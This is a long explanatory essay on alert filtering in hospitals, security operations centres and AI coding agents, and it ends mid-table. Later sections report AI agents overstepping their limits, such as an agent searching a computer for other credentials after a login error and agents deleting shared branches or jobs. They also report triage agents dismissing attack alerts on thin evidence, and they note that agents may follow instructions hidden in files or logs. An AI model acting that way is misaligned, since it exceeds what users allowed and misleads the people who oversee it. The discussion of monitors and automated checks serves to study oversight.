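The university's review board for research on people ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group got treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none were harmed, though The People's Pharmacy says some patients waited up to three days.

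The trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so patients whose treatment was delayed would have counted among the successes. This helps explain how an effective alert could cause delays. The 57.2% includes both clinicians who avoided a dangerous combination and clinicians whom the software kept from giving a necessary drug.

The hard stops led to about 85 more desired responses than expected at the control group's rate, or about 21 for each delay. If a delay were as bad as a serious bleed, the hard stop would be worthwhile only if at least one in 21 of the avoided combinations would have caused such a bleed. If a delay were a tenth as bad, about one in 210 would be enough. Four delays are too few for a reliable estimate, and the trial did not establish how many bleeds the hard stops prevented.

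The same group also tested a milder approach in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), which studied orders for warfarin with NSAIDs, the family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. One group of clinicians got a custom alert that they had to answer, and the other got a commercial alert that required no response. The custom alert did no better at preventing the combination. The two trials involved different drugs, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the hard stop worked because it was difficult to get past, and that an extra click is not enough.

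Hard stops should be rarer than ordinary alerts because an unnecessary warning wastes a few seconds, while an unnecessary hard stop can delay treatment. Under the rule for setting thresholds, if missing a dangerous combination is only twice as bad as an unnecessary hard stop, the software should block an order only when it is at least 33% likely to be dangerous. Hard stops therefore suit combinations that almost no patient needs, like those in the Brigham's tier 1. If some patients do need the combination, there must be a fast way to lift the hard stop at any hour.

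### Tuning detection rules in a SOC

SOC staff can reduce false alarms by raising a rule's threshold, adding exceptions, or requiring a second suspicious sign, but each change makes it easier for some attackers to go unnoticed. Suppose a rule flags fifty failed logins followed by a successful one from an unfamiliar address. If staff raise the threshold to a hundred, an attacker who guesses the password on the sixtieth try won't trigger the rule. If they exempt the computer that scans the network for weaknesses, an attacker who takes over that computer can guess passwords from it without triggering the rule. Because the rule requires an unfamiliar address, it already misses attackers working from inside the company's network.

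An attacker can also look for such gaps by testing which actions cause a reaction and then staying below the threshold. The slow network scans at the Illinois SOC stayed below it, whether or not the attackers knew what it was.

The safest exceptions depend on something that an attacker can't easily imitate. In the Moosmann test, Windows connection checks set off a false alarm. An exception for traffic that really goes to the Microsoft domain would hide very little, because attackers don't control Microsoft's servers. An exception for the computers that made the checks would hide anything else those computers did. Program names are also a poor basis for exceptions, since the card-stealing software at Neiman Marcus had almost the same name as the official payment program.

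Staff can sometimes make a rule more precise by describing the attack in more detail. The rule that fired on every sale of a drop table matched words that also occur in a database command. Also requiring the punctuation an intruder often needs to insert a command would stop the alerts on furniture sales. The narrower rule would miss attacks that work without that punctuation, so the SOC might keep the broader rule for its most sensitive databases.

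Merging repeated alerts loses less information than silencing the rule that produces them. If most of the 15,060 weekly alerts that Uetz and colleagues traced to six rules repeated the same few events, the SOC could show each event once, with a count and a list of affected computers. It should still raise a new alert when the activity changes, for example by spreading to another computer, because a merged alert can otherwise hide an attack's progress.

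Counting alerts can't show whether tuning has also removed warnings of real problems. At the Illinois SOC, alerts fell by more than 80% after the team improved its rules, but the 11 known attacks are too few to show even a large change in the miss rate.

A SOC can use staged attacks to check whether a rule still fires after tuning, although the Illinois researchers counted alerts from such tests as harmless triggers. The staff could record staged attacks, change the rule, and run the old and new versions on the recordings and on a week of normal traffic. This would show how many false alarms the change removed and which staged attacks the rule would now miss. A rule that passes may still miss attacks that nobody thought to stage.

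## Adding a second filter before the person

A SOC can keep its detection rules loose and have a second program decide which alerts an analyst sees. Hospitals can screen drug alerts in the same way. The second program has an easier task than the detector because real events are much more common among alerts than among all cases. It also has far fewer cases to judge, so it can spend more time on each one, for example by reading a computer's recent history or a patient's blood results.

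### How two filters combine

In the invented hospital, the ordering software raised 1,080 alerts a month, 90 for dangerous orders and 990 for harmless ones. Suppose a second program checks these alerts and passes on 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Doctors would then see 81 true alerts and 99 false ones. The two programs' detection rates multiply to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and their false-positive rates multiply to 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Precision rises from 8% to 45%. But the second program can only remove alerts, so 19 of the 100 dangerous orders now go through without a visible alert, up from 10.

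The rates multiply only if the errors are independent, meaning that the second program is no more likely to err on an order the detector got wrong than on any other. The two programs often share a source of error. If both use the same out-of-date medication list, both will warn about a drug the patient stopped taking last year.

The table compares several possible second programs. Each would catch 90% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones if tested on every order in the hospital. They differ only in how much their errors overlap with the detector's.

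| Second program | True alerts shown | False alerts shown | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Independent errors | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Partly shared errors | 86 | 495 | 15% |
| Identical errors | 90 | 990 | 8% |

With partly shared errors, the second program lets through half of the detector's false alarms, and most of the benefit disappears. The overlap also saves a few true alerts, because the detector had already missed some of the dangerous orders that the second program would miss. These programs would score the same if tested on all orders, so the useful test is on alerts that the detector has raised. A second program is most likely to help if it uses information that the detector lacks.

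The doctor also misses some true alerts, so the filter's benefit depends on how the doctor responds to the shorter list. Suppose a doctor recognizes 80% of 90 true alerts when they are mixed with 990 false ones, and so stops 72 dangerous orders. After the independent filter, the doctor sees only 81 true alerts and has to recognize 89% of them to stop the same 72. A doctor who still recognized 80% would stop 65, so the filter would save a lot of time but let about seven more dangerous orders through.

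### Grouping alerts into incidents

The mildest second filter groups related alerts into one incident without judging any of them. It might combine alerts that involve the same computer, user or outside address within a short time. Ndichu and colleagues describe an attack that starts with a fraudulent email and continues with a stolen password, logins to other computers, and the copying of data. Different tools may each raise one unremarkable alert, and only the sequence looks suspicious. Some newer methods represent the alerts as a graph, linking those that share a computer or a cause. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites the argument that such graphs can help analysts detect threats they would overlook in single alerts.

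Even a crude grouping rule can shrink the queue a great deal. *CT0* (2026), a paper on language models for cybersecurity, used 1,588,769 alerts from six environments in AIT-ADS, a public set of alerts from staged attacks. Combining alerts that shared a computer, a signature and a five-minute window left 47,064 groups, about one for every 34 alerts. Of those groups, 1,621 (3.4%) were connected to an attack.

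The test then ranked the groups and kept about a quarter of them, to simulate analysts' limited time. Ranking by a language model kept 6.0% of the attack groups, while ranking by the number of alerts in each group kept 42.4%. A random choice would have kept about 25%, so the model tended to rank attacks below other groups. It saw little more than the text of each signature and a rough count, which was evidently not enough to judge a group.

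Even the better ranking lost more than half of the attack groups, and it probably did well because the staged attacks were noisy. At the Illinois SOC, ranking by alert count would have put one successful attack with 1,101 alerts near the top of the list. The two other attacks that Zeek detected in that period had only 13 alerts between them and would probably have been near the bottom.

An analyst may still detect an attack when the filter drops some of its groups, though. A different model, with no special training in security, kept only 5.7% of the attack groups, but they came from 21 of the 48 attack stages. An analyst who finds one stage may be able to trace the others.

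### Ranking alerts by their context

A more ambitious filter judges each alert by the events around it. Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *NODOZE*, developed one that works as follows:

1. It uses a computer's records to trace the events connected to an alert, such as which program started which other program, what files they opened and where they connected.
2. It scores each event by how unusual it is in the organization's history.
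3. It spreads the scores along the links between events, so that an ordinary event with strange neighbors becomes more suspicious.
4. It combines the scores into one for the whole alert and ranks the alerts by it.

For example, a script that downloads a file might set off the same alert on two computers. On one, an update program starts the script every night, so the chain of events is familiar and its score is low. On the other, the script started after someone opened an email attachment, so the chain is unusual and the alert ranks higher.

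In a test on 364 alerts, *NoDoze* reports 86% fewer false alarms and more than 90 hours of analysts' time saved. That is at most 313 alerts removed, so the estimate assumes at least 17 minutes per alert, compared with five minutes per case in the Moosmann test. The alerts came from an enterprise with about 200 computers, according to *Hassan’s NoDoze Brings Triage to Security* (Mercer, 2019). Ndichu and colleagues list the test attacks as synthetic, so the result cannot show how many real attacks would rank at the bottom. An attacker who had been in the network for months might also have become part of the history that counts as normal.

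Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) object in *Carbon Filter* that inspecting an alert by tracing events can take more than a minute, and their own system uses clustering and fast search instead. At one minute each, the 13,800 alerts a day that remained for people at the Illinois SOC would keep about ten computers busy around the clock.

DeepCASE, a system from 2022, looks at the events that came before each alert and estimates how relevant each one is. It then clusters alerts whose relevant events are similar, and analysts label whole clusters. A new alert gets the label of the cluster it falls into. DeepCASE does not classify an alert if its history contains a type of event the system has never seen, according to *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), a case study by other researchers.

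The developers tested DeepCASE on 10.5 million alerts from a real SOC, of which 45,100 were attacks. Ndichu and colleagues report that it cut analysts' workload by 90.5% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. If that percentage refers to all the alerts, DeepCASE underestimated the risk of at most about 105. Even if all of them were attacks, that would be only about 0.2% of the attacks, a much better result than the others described here.

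Results may be worse elsewhere, partly because attacks can be much rarer. About one alert in 230 was an attack in this data set, compared with one in 13,000 at the Illinois SOC. Also, according to the case study, DeepCASE assumes that similar contexts deserve the same label, so an attack that looks like a familiar harmless sequence will be labeled harmless. Ndichu and colleagues add that attackers might insert events to cause this.

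### Closing alerts as past analysts did

Other filters learn directly from the analysts' decisions in a SOC's records. A developer collects past alerts and what analysts did with each one, and describes each alert by facts such as its type, its source, how often it fires, and how important the affected computer is. The developer then trains a statistical model, often a large set of decision trees, to predict the analyst's decision from these facts. The software closes a new alert if the model predicts with high confidence that an analyst would close it, and puts it near the front of the queue if the model predicts that an analyst would escalate it.

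*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system of this kind, which Ndichu and colleagues say has been used in a real SOC. Other researchers cite it as an example of a filter that removes a substantial part of the workload and has a low miss rate. But a filter that learns to imitate analysts is also scored against their decisions, so its measured miss rate is how often it closes alerts that analysts escalated. Closing a real attack that an analyst also closed counts as a success, so the share of real attacks lost could be much higher.

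Ndichu and colleagues say that filters in use typically aim for a miss rate below 2%. Their survey lists a 2021 system, built by some of them, that caught 99.6% of the most critical alerts with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That is an excellent result, but it comes from a single company and applies only to one class of alert.

A filter can also miss a large share of attacks while missing few alerts. At the Illinois SOC, a filter with a 2% miss rate would drop about 22 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks. If those 22 included all 13 alerts from the two quieter attacks, the filter would miss two of the three attacks.

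### Triage by language-model agents

Language-model agents can look for evidence that nobody selected in advance. The model reads an alert, decides what to search for in the logs, reads the results, and either searches again or gives a verdict.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several agents. One decides which of seven procedures fits the alert, such as those for an unusual login or a new user account. Others follow the procedures and fetch the evidence, and a last one writes the verdict. If any procedure gives a reason to escalate, the alert goes to an analyst. The researchers tested the system on part of a collection of several thousand investigations from working SOCs. They report a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. Each alert took about two and a half minutes, more than three times as long as with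 the single agent.

It is hard to tell how many attacks CORTEX missed. The paper bases its false-positive rate on alerts that the system judged not worth acting on but analysts thought needed action, which would normally be called misses. Its other main measure, F1, is an average of precision and the detection rate, weighted toward the lower of the two. CORTEX's F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action means that it missed at most 36% of them, and it may have missed far fewer. Four of the paper's seven researchers work for the company Fluency Security.

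Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, directly measured how many attack alerts agents miss. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through a SIEM and gave five kinds of agent the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from a staged attack. The agents sent 8.5% to 14% of the alerts to analysts, less than the 18% that came from the attack. The best agent missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

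The records of what the agents did suggest several reasons:

- **Empty searches.** Agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing had happened. One of them dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, and 30.3% when at least one returned something.
- **Checking their own work.** An agent that reviewed its own verdicts corrected 16 mistakes and turned 79 correct verdicts into mistakes. Another corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
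- **Closing too easily.** Four of the five agents had found less evidence when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated one, even though nobody would look at a dismissed alert again.

The agents' errors also overlapped. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts, but if their errors had been independent, with the same miss rates, they would have all missed at most about nine. All five used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and the same search tools. Sending an alert to an analyst whenever at least one agent escalated it would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, with 143 false alarms. Filters in series, where every filter has to pass an alert, would have caught far fewer attacks.

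Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another criticizes the proposal without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Dividing the work helped, though the critic's own contribution was too small to distinguish from chance.

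The test behind this result was easier than the five failures suggest. Two rules about failed requests to a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, while AIDA caught 218 with 12 false alarms. Nobody could have safely chosen those rules in advance, since ordinary visitors also make bad requests, but we can't tell from this sample whether AIDA would do well where simple rules fail. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that came from rarer stages of the attack. Three of its seven misses were identical to harmless log entries apart from details such as the time, so no filter could have told them apart by reading the alert alone.

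A second scenario with more varied attacks was a better test. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms, but 20 alerts are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. When AIDA ran with other models on a smaller sample, one small open model did as well as GPT-4.1, while another missed more than 90% of the attack alerts. Newer models may do considerably better or make different mistakes. With GPT-4.1, AIDA cost about 11 cents an alert, which would come to about $1,500 a day at the Illinois SOC's volume.

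Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, tested an assistant that investigates alerts but leaves the decision to an analyst. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC for 14 months and built an agent that looks up suspicious addresses, finds the computer and its owner, and drafts a report. The assistant lowers K, the cost of a check in the rule for when an alert is worth checking, and leaves precision unchanged. The three analysts who used it most seem to have saved 30% to 50% of their time per case, although that relies on their own estimates of how long the work took without it. One of them had estimated eight minutes for a routine case and 20 to 30 for a complex one without the assistant, and took a median of 20.6 minutes with it.

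Analysts chose the study's 108 cases themselves, and nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. The published counts imply that analysts agreed with the assistant on all 38 cases it judged harmless. It may have been right every time, or the analysts may have overlooked the same things it did. They disagreed mostly when it was more suspicious than they were. Of the 40 cases it called uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless, and 15 of those involved the same kind of encrypted connection, which students at the university often set up. The assistant had no way to look up the base rate for such connections.

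### Learning from overrides and closed alerts

Ordering software records every time a doctor overrides a drug alert, so hospitals could easily train a model on these records to predict which alerts doctors will override. The software could then hide those alerts.

The later intensive care study shows the problem with this idea. Clinicians accepted 8 of every 100 interaction alerts and wrongly dismissed 17. A model that predicted their decisions perfectly would show the 8 accepted alerts and hide the other 92. Judged by the hospital's records, it would never make a mistake, and the acceptance rate would rise from 8% to 100%, but it would hide 17 of the 25 useful alerts.

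At first, patients would be no worse off, because clinicians were going to dismiss those 17 alerts anyway. But a filter is meant to help clinicians notice the useful alerts, and this one would have removed two thirds of them. A real model would predict less accurately, so it would also hide some of the 8 alerts that clinicians would have accepted. Improving its predictions would fix that error, but the filter would still remove the useful alerts that clinicians dismiss.

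Hiding repeated alerts is a safer use of the same records, since clinicians in the New York clinics almost never accepted a drug alert they had already overridden for the same patient. The software could hide the repeat until something relevant changes, such as a blood result or a dose. The original override may still have been wrong, so this is best limited to interactions that rarely cause serious harm.

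For a more ambitious filter, a hospital could train the model on chart reviewers' judgments instead of doctors' clicks, since reviewers can mark an alert as useful even if the doctor dismissed it. Chart review is slow, but the hospital could concentrate on the types of alert that fire most often.

In a SOC, the records are even less reliable. The Illinois team, for example, must have closed most alerts in bulk or left them unread. If the records mark such an alert as "closed", a model may learn that it was harmless, although nobody judged it. Analysts also make mistakes when they decide carefully, and in the Moosmann test they missed real threats. Ndichu and colleagues warn that a filter trained on tired analysts' decisions may learn the biases it is supposed to correct.

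Once the filter closes a type of alert automatically, analysts stop reviewing that type, so they make no new decisions that could show the filter is wrong. If the developer trains the next version on the latest records, that version partly learns from the previous version's decisions.

As with retired drug warnings, someone can review a random sample of the closed alerts, ideally without knowing what the filter decided. In the intensive care example, a reviewer who checked 100 hidden alerts would find about 18 useful ones. Sampling would work badly in a SOC, however. If one alert in 13,000 comes from a successful attack, a reviewer would have to check about 13,000 closed alerts to expect to find one, and more if the filter does better than chance. A SOC can learn more by staging attacks and counting how many of the resulting alerts the filter closes.

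### Few tests in working SOCs

Most published filters have not been tested under real SOC conditions. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies that tested ways to filter, rank, group or explain alerts with AI. Only nine used real SOC data or took place in a working SOC, and four of those nine shared at least one author with the review. Another 65 relied on public test sets or detailed simulations, and 13 had only limited or simulated evidence. None of the 30 studies on connecting related alerts took place in a working SOC.

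Only one of the 87 studies tested a system in more than one environment, but a model can learn facts that are true in only one place. For example, it may learn that a certain computer's alerts are always harmless because that computer runs the company's security scans. At another company, a computer with the same name or address could be one that an attacker has taken over. Some researchers also train their models on data recorded after the test period, which inflates the results. Few studies test what happens when an attacker knows about the filter and tries to look harmless. An attacker can also write instructions into something that ends up in the logs, and a language-model agent may follow them.

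Ndichu and colleagues recommend comparing every system with a simple method, such as ranking alerts by severity, and reporting how much of the queue the system removes at a fixed miss rate. They found very few negative results in the literature, so the failure reported in *CT0*, where a language model did worse than counting alerts, is unusual mainly because it was published.

The available data limit what researchers can test. The largest public collection of alerts that Ndichu and colleagues found, Microsoft's GUIDE, has 1.6 million alerts from about 6,100 organizations and the verdicts they received. But it doesn't include the steps of each investigation, so researchers can't tell a careful verdict from a hasty one. Another dataset, AIT-ADS, shows which alerts came from an attack, but its attacks are staged and it includes no analysts' decisions. Researchers can use GUIDE to measure how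 often a filter agrees with analysts and AIT-ADS to measure how often it catches staged attacks, but neither shows how many real attacks the filter and the analysts would both miss.

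## How people handle approval prompts and reports produced by AI

A coding agent is a program that changes software at a developer's request, using a language model to decide which files to edit and which commands to run. It works on the developer's computer, often with their passwords and access rights, so a mistake can delete files or publish private data before anyone notices. Many agents therefore prompt the developer for permission before they act.

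Unlike a drug warning or an intrusion alarm, a permission prompt appears for every action of a certain kind, such as running a command, whether or not the action looks suspicious. It therefore misses almost none of the dangerous actions it covers, but its precision is only the base rate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, only one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, and the developer has to spot it.

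### Why coding agents ask first

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, the company keeps an internal log of cases in which its coding agent, Claude Code, did something its user had not intended. The post gives several examples adapted from this log:

- A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.
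- A user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.
- An agent ran into a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials it could use.

Anthropic calls this overeager behavior, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. An agent can also misjudge how much damage an action will do, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page. Asking the user makes sense in the first two examples because the user knows which branches and which job they meant.

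Developers who tire of the prompts can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm. But they have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need the network break the isolation. They can instead switch off all the prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

### What the approval rates show

Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval.

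Like an override rate, an approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, because even a perfect reviewer would approve every harmless command. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and argues only that such a high rate suggests many users click by reflex. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users who objected most often may have changed their settings and stopped seeing prompts.

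The gap between plans and commands is more informative, but attention is only one possible reason for it. Developers may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, but they usually reject a command to prevent damage, so even a fully attentive developer would probably reject more plans than commands. Reading a plan is also a better use of time, since plans are in plain language and more than a third need a change. The 39% does show that these users don't approve everything the agent proposes.

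Users' settings are a clearer sign that the prompts annoy people. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. (It is unclear whether these two percentages are of all users or only of those with rules.) The share of users with rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

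Some of these choices may be sensible, since a developer working in a sandbox has little need for prompts. Others are an extreme form of alert fatigue that doesn't show up in the approval rate, which counts only the prompts that still appear.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

To test whether people read approval prompts, researchers have to include one that people should reject. Anthropic did this in an experiment published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study, which took place in an environment set up for the experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

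Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its auto mode, an automated check that approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

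| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that got past the check. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. Having these testers review whatever the check allowed would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

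Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with desensitization, but the testers may also have reasonably concluded that prompts in this study were harmless. People who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, since someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts and a long session may involve a harder task. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random or how many testers saw it late.

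Whatever caused the decline, it explains only a small part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or they may have read the commands and not recognized the danger. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but slowing people down would help only with the first.

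Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3% of them, as ordinary users do, then early in a session they were several times more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. After 50 prompts, they refused 5% of dangerous commands, which would be only slightly more than the rate for harmless ones.

The test conditions could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had nothing to lose, whereas a developer who approves a bad command may lose a week's work. Developers also know their own code, so they are more likely to notice a command that doesn't belong. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful, and one dangerous command per session is probably far more than most developers see. Since each tester saw only one, the study also can't show whether people become more careful after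 a close call.

Anthropic sells the product and published these results when it announced that it was making the check the default on several of its plans. It has not said how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 89% could depend heavily on how the check handled one or two of them. The testers' figure would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that most of them approved a command they should have refused, but the exact gap between the testers and the check is much less certain.

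Anthropic's data from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. But users chose their own mode and may use different modes for different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm.

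### An automated check in place of the prompt

The check works like the second filters in security operations centers, with two stages in series. Before the first stage, the software lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review and undo. The rest go to a language model:

1. The model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
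2. If the answer is to block, the model looks at the same action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not get a bad action approved by arguing, for example, that the user had already agreed to it. Including the explanations and the results of earlier commands also made the check less accurate in tests.

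Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases of overeager behavior:

| | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would block 850 and the second would release all but 40 of those. But the second stage also releases about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first caught. Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

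With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, just as a SOC's records leave out undiscovered attacks.

The August experiment's miss rate was lower, at 11%, but its commands were "clearly dangerous", whereas the real cases were often ambiguous. A person can also add the most in ambiguous cases. For example, the user who said "cancel my job" knows which job they meant, which the check can only infer.

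In March, Anthropic called the 17% a big improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviews every action. In August, it still recommended that users personally review important changes to live systems. The tester experiment suggests that careful reviewers are uncommon, but it didn't include people working on their own live systems.

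### Why a false alarm costs little when the agent retries

When the check blocks an action, it returns the refusal to the agent without interrupting the user, and tells the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry. The software brings in the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is present, it ends the session.

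This lowers the best threshold for blocking. If a missed dangerous action is as bad as interrupting a developer 1,000 times, then under the cost rule the software should interrupt the developer for any action that is at least 0.1% likely to be dangerous. If a retry is only a tenth as bad as an interruption, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. The check can block actions that are much less likely to be dangerous than those that would justify asking a person.

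False alarms still matter because they interrupt the agent's work. At the first stage's false-alarm rate of 8.5%, the check would block about one harmless action in 12, and a session would reach its 20th refusal after about 235 harmless actions. At 0.4%, that would take about 5,000, and a session with 200 harmless actions would average less than one false block. Under manual approval, the developer could have to answer 200 prompts in that session.

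Retrying also has a risk that asking a person doesn't, because the 17% miss rate applies to single actions and an agent that keeps trying gets several chances. If an agent responded to each refusal by trying an equally dangerous alternative, and the check missed each one independently at that rate, there would be a 43% chance that one got through within three attempts. This is a pessimistic case, since most agents probably do find a safer way, and the check would often catch the second attempt for the same reason as the first.

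### How developers oversee their agents

Anthropic's figures cover the moment of approval, but developers also supervise agents before and after it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, which has its own coding agents.

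The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, such as by listing things the agent must never delete; planning with the agent; watching it work; and reviewing the result. Most of their effort went into planning and reviewing. They rarely watched the agent in real time, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They were more likely to notice a problem because a task was taking unusually long.

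This was partly a reasonable response to how they worked. They broke projects into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Correcting an agent mid-task also worked badly. One developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Reviewing the result was harder than it sounds. Developers found it slow to read code they had not written, and one spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because the agent's code was unfamiliar. When they asked the agent to fix an error, they felt they had to read everything again, since it might have changed other parts too. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers relied on four shortcuts:

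- **The plan stands in for the work.** If the plan looked good, developers assumed that the agent had followed it. One said, "I don't care what it does in between."
- **Passing tests stand in for correct code.** Some developers read the test results instead of the code, even when the agent had also written the tests.
- **A quick look is enough.** Developers skimmed summaries, file lists and the names of functions for anything odd.
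- **The agent probably knows better.** Developers trusted it most in areas they knew least. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

The first shortcut may help explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans. A developer who won't read all the code has the best chance to influence it by reviewing the plan. But an agent can write a good plan and then depart from it, and a developer who reads only the plan won't notice. The last shortcut is more worrying because it weakens the review most where the developer is least able to spot a mistake. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker reassurance than it seems, since agents can make the same errors, as the SOC triage agents did.

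One developer working on a large shared system said he read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents work freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on. Both practices fit the idea that people check when a mistake would have consequences for them.

Interviews can show that shortcuts exist, but not how many errors they let through. The sample was small and consisted of experienced, enthusiastic users at well-funded companies. Dhanorkar and colleagues think less experienced developers would struggle more. The interviews also predate the Claude Code figures by about a year, and developers who now let agents run for hours may find planning and spot checks less adequate.

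In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the interviews to argue that agents' users are given an unreasonable role. Like a doctor interrupted by a drug alert, the user is trying to finish a task but is also expected to judge the safety of each step, which means keeping track of a long, fast-moving record of what the agent has done. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that relying on AI wears away the skills people need to supervise it. The paper draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment, and Passi worked on both papers, so the two are not independent.

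### AI-written vulnerability reports at the curl project

Some people have to review what other people's AI systems produce. One well-documented example is the maintainers of curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of phones, cars and computers. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and the maintainers have to judge every report. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, has often written publicly about how this has gone.

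At first, AI made the reports worse. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that about 20% of the reports in 2025 were "AI slop", low-quality text from a language model, and that only about 5% had proved to be real vulnerabilities by early July. According to LWN, a Linux and open-source news site, he estimated that one report in six used to be real. He suspected people were after the money, since curl paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

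Early in 2026, the curl project's bug bounty program received seven reports within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. None of the 20 reports since the start of the year had identified a vulnerability, although some described ordinary bugs that took time to deal with. The project stopped paying rewards on February 1.

Within weeks the reports improved sharply. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to its 2024 level of 15% or 16%, although almost every report now involved AI. Ending the rewards may have driven off people who were only after money, and the models had also become better at finding flaws. The two changes came so close together that their effects can't be separated using curl's figures. But maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend,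 which curl's decision about rewards can't explain.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
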